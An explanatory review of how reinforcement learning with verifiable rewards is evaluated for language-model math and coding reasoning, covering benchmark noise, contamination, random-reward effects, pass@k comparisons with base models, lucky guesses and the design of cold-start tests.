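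Unequal sampling can also make published scores hard to reproduce. Some papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the base model far fewer attempts, which makes the extra attempts look like a gain from training. Tu and colleagues re-tested well-known models with matched budgets. On AIME 2024, for example, their scores differed from the published ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B. They conclude that RLVR remains effective but that several widely cited gains shrink substantially or disappear.

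### Thirty problems and one run

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model solved each problem with probability 0.3, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. The difference between two such models' single-run scores would have a standard deviation of almost 12 points. A ten-point improvement could easily appear even if training had not changed the model's accuracy.

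Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. Changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices made during sampling, gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the scores. Running the same evaluation on different computer clusters moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. In the idealized example, ten runs per model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 3.7 points.

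They then re-tested published models with ten runs on the AIME tests and three on MATH-500. Ten of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning starting from DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which had already learned to reason from R1's written solutions. Only one of the ten, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across benchmarks, though two of the other nine, the L1 models, were meant to give shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. Another seven models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models, improved much more consistently, though not on every test.

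| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 | 84.9 → 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
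| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

Open-RS3's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the apparent gain disappeared with more runs. For most of the models trained from Qwen base models, the gain on MATH-500 is far larger than the variation between runs. Repeated runs reduce only sampling noise, however. They do not test whether a gain on one set of 30 problems will carry over to another 30, and for LIMR and Oat-Zero, the gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025.

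Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret that pattern as overfitting to older benchmarks. The two models' training data or their developers' choices may have suited the 2024 problems, or the base model may have already seen those problems.

### Remembered answers

Popular test problems are widely available online, often with their solutions, and pretraining data come largely from the web. A base model that has seen a problem may have memorized the answer but fail to recall it on most attempts. RLVR can then raise the score by making recall more reliable, without improving the model's reasoning.

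Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

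The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model. The cut-off point matters because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, both models completed a few AIME 2025 problems exactly, which they could not have memorized. Given 60%, guessing no longer seems to help, and the difference between old and new tests is hard to explain without contamination.

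To test RLVR on problems whose answers the model had not memorized, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions of any length. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The gain from bad rewards therefore disappeared on these new problems. The experiment shows that RLVR can improve arithmetic the model has not memorized, but it can't by itself show how much of the MATH-500 gain came from memory, because long calculations and competition problems require different skills.

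Training data can also contaminate a benchmark without containing its exact questions. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems. Lambert suspects that its training data contained many problems with the same wording and different numbers, which a test for exact copies would miss. A model trained on such data might do well on a variant it has never seen and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

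### Rewards with no information

In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points when rewards were assigned at random, compared with 29.1 points when they were based on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model cannot have learned new mathematics from them.

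Their explanation starts with clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the rollout. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.01 hits its upper limit at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model drifts toward what it already tends to write.

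The drift happened to help this Qwen model, which often reasons by writing code and answers more accurately when it does, even though nothing runs the code. Under the bad rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Lambert reports that the rise depended on clipping, as the explanation implies. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same drift in a much simpler setting, where the choice was between two actions with equal average reward. GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

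Bad rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. On this account, they failed because a drift toward common habits raises the score only if those habits lead to correct answers more often than the alternatives do. The same condition may explain why Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise connects surprising results of this kind, including training on a single example, to how well the model already fits the task.

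Researchers disagree about why training with bad rewards can raise benchmark scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations: clipping, contamination, and the strength of the starting model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 paper on memorization in Qwen2.5, proposes that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems were not in Qwen's data, and that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Clean training problems don't rule out contamination of the test problems, which the truncated prompts were used to measure.

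The best evidence that contamination is not the only explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used correct and random rewards to train saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. Once mid-training had begun, random rewards sometimes produced large gains.

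In one experiment, two versions of the model were trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training. With rollouts from the later version, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. With rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier one gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. Since the training signal was identical, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

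One run in the study, trained with random rewards, rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16, and the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run by its test score also uses information about correct answers, which random rewards were supposed to exclude, so the averages are a better guide to the effect of random rewards.

A random-reward run can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones, and only that difference depends on the rewards being correct. Measured from the higher baseline, the random-reward gain on MATH-500 falls from 21 points to about 6, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that such gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

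### Real gains that are still sharpening

Some gains remain after all of these checks. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill whose gains were consistent across benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared it with its starting model over several attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points at pass@1, 0.6 points at pass@5 and 0.2 points at pass@10. It was more reliable, but after ten attempts it had solved hardly any more problems than its starting model. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank more slowly, from 4.4 points to 2.2.

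Open Reasoner Zero's starting model scored zero on AIME 2025 in all ten runs, and the trained model scored 15.7%. That makes it look like a better candidate for a model that learned to solve new problems, but ten failures per problem are weak evidence that the base model can't solve them. If the base model had a 1% chance of solving each of the 30 problems on any given attempt, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts, yet it would solve about 92% of the problems if given 256 attempts at each.

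Zhang and colleagues provide the most carefully controlled case. They removed all problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 from the training data, gave both models the same prompt, used separate problems to choose the final version of the trained model, and sampled 512 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems. Pass@1 for Qwen3-4B rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, a gain far too large to be explained by variation between runs. At 16 attempts, the trained model solved 39.4% of the problems and the base model 31.0%, and an evaluator who stopped there might have reported that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. At 256 attempts, the two models were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

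## Given many attempts, does the base model solve what the trained model solves?

For most of the models and benchmarks tested, the base model solves what the trained model solves if it gets enough attempts. When both models get hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, the base model usually catches up and often ends slightly ahead. How far ahead it ends depends partly on how long the training ran. Some of the correct answers that the base model reaches only after many attempts may be lucky guesses, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

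### Up to 1,024 attempts per problem

Yue and colleagues made the first broad comparison in April 2025. They mostly tested models that other teams had trained and released, each against its starting model.

| Task | Starting models | Trained versions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
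| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. The programming models started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, because reinforcement learning for code tends to be unstable when it starts from a model that has only been pretrained.

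Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt and the same settings: a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 16,384 tokens in most tests, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens that together make up the last 5% of probability. They drew 1,024 rollouts per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and 128 on most of the larger mathematics sets. The prompts contained no worked examples, although evaluators commonly give a pretrained model a few to show it how to lay out an answer. As a result, the base models often wrote unformatted or meaningless answers, which if anything made the test harder for them.

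All the comparisons had similar results. The trained model led with one attempt, but its lead shrank as the number of attempts, k, grew, and the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The base models also overtook Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B on AIME 2024, though they started nearly 30 points behind. Code and image problems followed the same pattern.

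A trained model's answers are less varied than the base model's, which alone could explain the result. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

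### The loss grows with training

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
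| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model at step 450 solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than the base model did. Most of that loss came after step 150. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points. Those 300 steps mostly made the model more reliable on the training problems.

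After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, a model still solves almost as many problems as its base model when both are given many attempts (large k). Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k, but the scores are much closer than that suggests in their own comparison of six algorithms, which uses GRPO scores from step 150.

| Algorithm | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
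|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 67.0% | 96.4% |

On MATH-500, all six trained models scored above the base model. On the Omni-MATH test, three scored above it and three below. The largest lead there was 0.6 points, or about five problems. These scores come from a single set of 256 rollouts per problem, and a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any such set. Most of these differences are therefore best treated as ties. Pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test more than doubled under every algorithm, so training sharpened the model with little or no loss in what it could solve in 256 attempts.

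Wu and colleagues saw the same decline when they used the DAPO algorithm to train DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. They gave the starting model and each later version 256 attempts at each of the 675 problems in OlympiadBench. After 30 steps, the trained model solved 13 problems that the starting model had not, and failed 22 that the starting model had solved. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. These results support a narrower claim than Yue's team makes. A short run can raise one-shot accuracy a great deal while barely reducing the range of problems the model can solve, but longer training reduces that range more.

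### Which problems, and which solutions?

Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

For programming, the paper lists results on a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four problems that the base model solved, and solved one that the base model didn't, number 430. That problem is a small exception to the rule that the base model solves whatever the trained model solves. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because a program has to pass every test. It could still be sampling luck, if the base model solves the problem only very rarely.

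Solving the same problems doesn't necessarily mean using the same solutions. To compare the solutions themselves, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the base model finds the trained model's answers. The measure is perplexity. For an answer of T tokens y₁, …, y_T to a problem x, it is

exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

where P is the probability the base model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model predicted every token with certainty. They picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from both models. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the less surprising of the base model's own answers. They conclude that the base model was already likely to write such answers.

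Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity detects rare steps poorly because it averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on three tokens that the base model gives a probability of one in 1,000 each. Compared with tokens the model is sure of, those three raise the perplexity by only about 2%, but they make the solution a billion times less likely. If training taught the model those three steps, this test would barely show it.

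The same difficulty affects a similar measurement by Wu and colleagues. They measured both models' perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to OlympiadBench problems that only the trained model solved, and found 1.41 for the base model and 1.28 for the trained one. They call this difference modest and infer that the base model could already write the trained model's new solutions, but rarely. Over 1,000 tokens, though, this difference makes the exact text about 10^42 times more likely under the trained model. Much of that may reflect wording and layout, since the same solution can be written in many ways, so the figure doesn't establish that the model learned new reasoning either.

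### The contrast with distillation

Pass@k can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. In the distillation test by Yue and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, whereas Oat-Zero, which was trained with RLVR from the same base model, scored lower than the base model at large k. The lack of measured expansion after RLVR is therefore not just due to pass@k being unable to detect it.

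But DeepSeek's model and Oat-Zero differ in training problems and amount of training as well as in training method. For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 problems, one by supervised training on written solutions and the other with DAPO. The table shows how many problems each version gained and lost relative to the base model at 256 attempts.

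| Benchmark | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH-500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 101 | 50 | 48 | 112 |

Supervised training gained twice as many problems as it lost, while DAPO lost roughly twice as many as it gained. This fits the methods, since only supervised training shows the model solutions it did not write. DAPO still gained 48 problems, so the result does not rule out new successes from RLVR.

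### What the support theorem rules out

Wu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little expansion. They define a model's support as the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. According to their theorem, training on a model's own rollouts cannot add to this set. An answer with a probability of exactly zero never appears in a rollout, so the updates can't reinforce it.

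But a language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so every correct answer is already in the support and the theorem excludes nothing. (The tests are a partial exception. With top-p at 0.95, the software never picks the tokens it ignores, so a solution that needs one of them really does have zero probability under those settings.)

Wu and colleagues therefore define a practical version, which includes only correct answers whose probability is above a small threshold ε. Here they can't say that an answer below the threshold stays there, only that its probability can't grow arbitrarily fast. For training that only penalizes wrong answers, they show that K updates with step size η multiply the probability of a T-token answer by at most

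exp(2ηTK)

They argue that if ε is close enough to zero, multiplying it by any fixed number still gives a negligible result. That is true in the limit, but the factor can be large in a real run. With η = 0.00001, a 1,000-token answer and 1,000 updates, it is e^20, or about 485 million. The bound would then allow an answer with a probability of one in a billion to reach almost 50%, though it doesn't show that this happens.

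Another of their results describes the best model that training with a KL penalty could reach on a single problem. This ideal model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same weight, w = exp(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the base model's success rate is p, the new one is

wp / (1 − p + wp)

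With p = 0.0001 and w = 100,000, the success rate rises to 91%, which an evaluator with 1,024 attempts per problem would usually record as expansion. Wu and colleagues accept that reweighting can bring rare solutions within practical reach. The theorem is therefore compatible with expansion when it is defined by a number of attempts, and how often such expansion happens has to be measured in experiments.

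In the formula, w is at least 1, so no problem's success rate falls and pass@k can't fall at any k. The losses in the experiments must therefore come from something the ideal case leaves out. Real training uses only a few rollouts per problem, and an update from one problem can reduce the chance of solving another.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues measured how often expansion happens by comparing several trained models with their starting models, using many more attempts per problem than Yue's team. They made up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others, which covered factual questions, science, logic and programming. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which they tested only on mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each.

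| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

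Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing, because luck decides whether a very rare success turns up in a given set of attempts, but the two columns would then be about equal on average. The differences for ProRL's model and Skywork are far too large to be chance, although ProRL argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. The differences for the two AceReason models are also unlikely to be chance. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2, the gains and losses are too close to rule out chance.

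The tests also left less room for gains than for losses. AceReason-7B's starting model solved 93% of the mathematics problems, so the trained model could gain at most 107, and it gained five. Some gains may also be problems that the starting model could solve, but very rarely, since a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about four in 10,000.

Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that programs generate and check, left more room for improvement. Wu and colleagues tested the starting model and ProRL on puzzles that ProRL's developers had reported the starting model struggled with. For each type of puzzle, the table shows the percentage each model solved at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues report.

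| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 20 points | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Continuing one-dimensional colour patterns (ARC 1D) | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Planning moves of boxes (Boxnet) | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Probabilities with dice | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Family relationships | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

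Boxnet is the strongest case for expansion here because the 15-point gap remains after more than 16,000 attempts. However, Wu and colleagues note that the starting model often failed to write its Boxnet answers in the required format. They made the checker more forgiving, but formatting may still account for part of the gap. They attribute other gains to the trained model combining steps that the starting model could already do separately.

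Whether ProRL appears to solve new dice puzzles depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. ProRL solved all of the puzzles within 32 attempts. The starting model had solved 54% after 2,048 attempts and all of them after 8,192, so an evaluator who stopped at 2,048 would have counted nearly half of the puzzles as new successes. But the answer to a dice puzzle is a single fraction, and a model may sometimes guess it by luck in thousands of attempts.

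### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a lucky guess the same as a sound solution, so it becomes less informative as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models guess more often than trained models, lucky guesses could explain some of their catching up at large k.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer, are correct. It is otherwise estimated in the same way as pass@k.

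Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B. The base model caught up on AIME when they measured ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when they measured CoT-Pass@K, even at 1,024 attempts. They explain this by arguing that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding right answers indirectly favours sound reasoning.

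There were too many solutions for people to read, so Wen's team had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model grade them, checking each one several times. The result depends on how reliable that grader is, and its mistakes add up over many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts one flawed solution in 100, a model that reaches the right number by luck 100 times has a 63% chance of getting credit at least once. A grader might also reject sound reasoning from a base model because it is terse or badly laid out, which would exaggerate the trained model's lead.

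Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They read every solution that ended in the right answer for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer repeatedly without showing any reasoning and dropped the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30.

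| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | Trained model: problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(The base model had solved a seventh AIME problem, but Yue and colleagues left it out because the solution skipped steps and they couldn't tell whether it was sound.) On these problems, the base model's correct answers were no more due to luck than the trained model's. The pass@k curves on the 18 remaining AIME problems looked much like those on the full set.

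Even a human reader has to decide how strictly to grade a solution. Yue and colleagues print a solution by Qwen2.5-7B to an AIME problem about the 900 residents of a town as an example of correct reasoning. After rejecting the impossible results of two earlier attempts, the model sets up the right equation and gets the right answer, 73. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 where the sum should be 905, so the two errors cancel out. Whether the solution counts as correct depends on whether the grader excuses arithmetic errors when the method is right.

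The hand checks and CoT-Pass@K also cover different cases. The hand checks cover a few dozen problems, and the AIME checks are of a 7-billion-parameter model. Wen's team tested a much stronger training run on a 32-billion-parameter model. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the smaller base model's success, but it might explain part of the larger model's success on AIME. The programming results are the best evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation, because the starting models caught up there too, and a randomly guessed program almost never passes all its tests.

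### Twenty-nine newly solved problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared to have learned to solve, because it got them wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
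| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems. They had been labeled "wrong before RLVR" because of a single wrong answer, for which the model always took its most likely next token. When it sampled its answers normally, the base model solved these problems nearly a quarter of the time on the first attempt. Relying on one failed answer can thus easily make sharpening look like a new ability. We can learn little from this check about problems that the base model fails hundreds of times in a row.

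Du and colleagues also found that longer training can improve more than the format of the answers. In a short run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the gain came from formatting. They then restarted from the point where progress had seemed to stop and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model.

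They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The error margins they report for the short run imply a test of about 120 problems. If the longer run used a test of the same size, the model gained about 13 correct answers, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The gain is also in accuracy, which sharpening alone can raise. Someone would have to sample the base model repeatedly on those 13 problems, as Du's team did with the 29, to find out whether there were any it couldn't solve.

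## How is a test built on which the base model starts from zero?

A cold-start test contains only problems that the base model fails, so sharpening can't explain a gain on it. If the base model fails all 1,024 attempts at each problem in a set and the trained model solves 40% of the problems on its first attempt, the trained model has gained an ability that repeated sampling from the base model didn't reveal.

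Such a test also makes the training record easier to interpret. At first every rollout fails and the reward can't guide the model, so the first success must come from something else. It may come from a very rare lucky rollout, training on other problems, or extra information such as a hint. Logging the first correct rollout on each problem helps distinguish these causes.

A cold-start test depends on the base model starting at zero, or close enough to it. Most of the work in designing one goes into checking this and finding out how large a "gain" would appear without any training.

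### Establishing the zero

A model that fails n attempts in a row may still have a success rate p above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |
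| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a model's success rate on a problem is exactly at the bound, it has a 95% chance of solving the problem in another n attempts. A model that fails a problem eight times could therefore still have a 95% chance of solving it in the next eight attempts.

A single failure is very little evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, even when the software always picks the most likely token. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to test Qwen3-8B, with no additional training, twice on the same 200 problems from MATH-500. Between the two runs, nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, mainly because the server processes many requests together, which can slightly change the model's output.

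How low the bound needs to be depends on how many rollouts the training draws. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 128 problems per step with eight rollouts each, which comes to about 471,000 rollouts by step 460. If every problem had a success rate of 0.03%, the unchanged base model would produce about 140 correct answers in that many rollouts, which could start the learning without any exploration. To claim that training found solutions the base model would practically never have sampled, an evaluator needs a bound well below one success in the number of rollouts the run spends on such problems. Few evaluators can run that many attempts at each problem.

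### Pooling attempts over a family of problems

When the problems are all of one kind, pooling the results gives a low upper bound on the base model's success rate with fewer attempts at each problem. Suppose a program generates 100 puzzles of the same type and size, and the base model fails 128 attempts at each. The bound for any one puzzle is 2.3%, but pooling all 12,800 failures gives a bound of 0.023% for that kind of puzzle.

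The lower figure assumes that the puzzles are about equally hard. Suppose instead that one in every 100 puzzles the program can generate is so easy that the model always solves it. About 37% of random sets of 100 puzzles will contain no easy ones. The evaluator would then see 12,800 failures and report a bound of 0.023%, although the model's average success rate on the family is at least 1%.

This assumption isn't needed if the base model attempts each of 12,800 different puzzles once. Each attempt is then an independent draw from the whole family, so the bound holds for the family's average success rate however much the difficulty varies. The model may still be able to solve some particular puzzles. Competition problems don't form a uniform family, so each needs its own bound.

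Evaluators can also pool repeated tests of the same problem. Xu and colleagues pooled eleven separate evaluations of their untrained model on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. Each evaluation made 128 attempts per problem, for a total of 1,408. The model never solved ten of the problems, which puts an upper bound of about 0.2% on its success rate for each.

### Problems that failed by bad luck

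A problem enters a cold-start set because the base model failed it, but some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. If it tries each problem 128 times, it will fail every attempt on about 53 of them, and these go into the test. With another 128 attempts at each of the 53, the same model will solve about 25. If someone had trained the model between the two rounds, those 25 would look like newly solved problems.

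Xu and colleagues measured this selection effect on their AIME problems. In one evaluation the untrained model left 25 problems unsolved, and in a second it solved seven of them, or 28%. Across all 110 ordered pairs of the eleven evaluations, the untrained model solved an average of 17.6% of the problems it had missed in the first of the pair. Versions of the model fine-tuned on their own selected answers scored between 16.7% and 36.4% on the same measure, which overlaps heavily with the untrained model's results. Versions distilled from a stronger model scored between 54.5% and 66.7%, well above any of the untrained model's results.

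The remedy is to sample the base model again on the selected problems, with as many attempts as the trained model gets. Only the trained model's improvement over this new result counts. The original failures can't serve as the baseline because the problems were chosen for those failures.

Requiring more than one correct answer is only a partial remedy. It would have removed all seven problems that the untrained model "newly solved", because each had exactly one correct answer in 128. Across the 110 comparisons, however, the untrained model still passed the stricter rule on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Xu and colleagues found that estimates of this background rate were unreliable with four evaluations and stabilized only with about nine.

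They recommend comparing the trained model's number of correct answers on each problem with the pooled 1,408 base attempts, using an exact statistical test and correcting for the number of problems tested. To check the test, they held out each of the eleven base evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from the trained model. They found no improvement in any of the eleven. The test would detect a real rise from zero to a success rate of 2.4% about four times in five.

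Picking problems because some method succeeded on them creates the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of their base and trained models. The base model writes most of each answer, but where the two models' top-ranked next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. They examined eight AIME problems that both models had failed in all 16 attempts and the hybrid had solved at least once. The hybrid was correct in 12 of its 128 attempts on these problems (9.4%), but with 256 attempts per problem, its accuracy fell to 3.6%.

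Neither the hybrid nor the problems had changed. The first figure was too high because a problem could get on the list only through a lucky result. Zhang and colleagues did not count the eight as evidence that the hybrid can solve problems the trained model cannot. Sixteen failures were also weak evidence that the base model could not solve a problem, since it solved twice as many of the 120 AIME problems with 256 attempts per problem as with 16.

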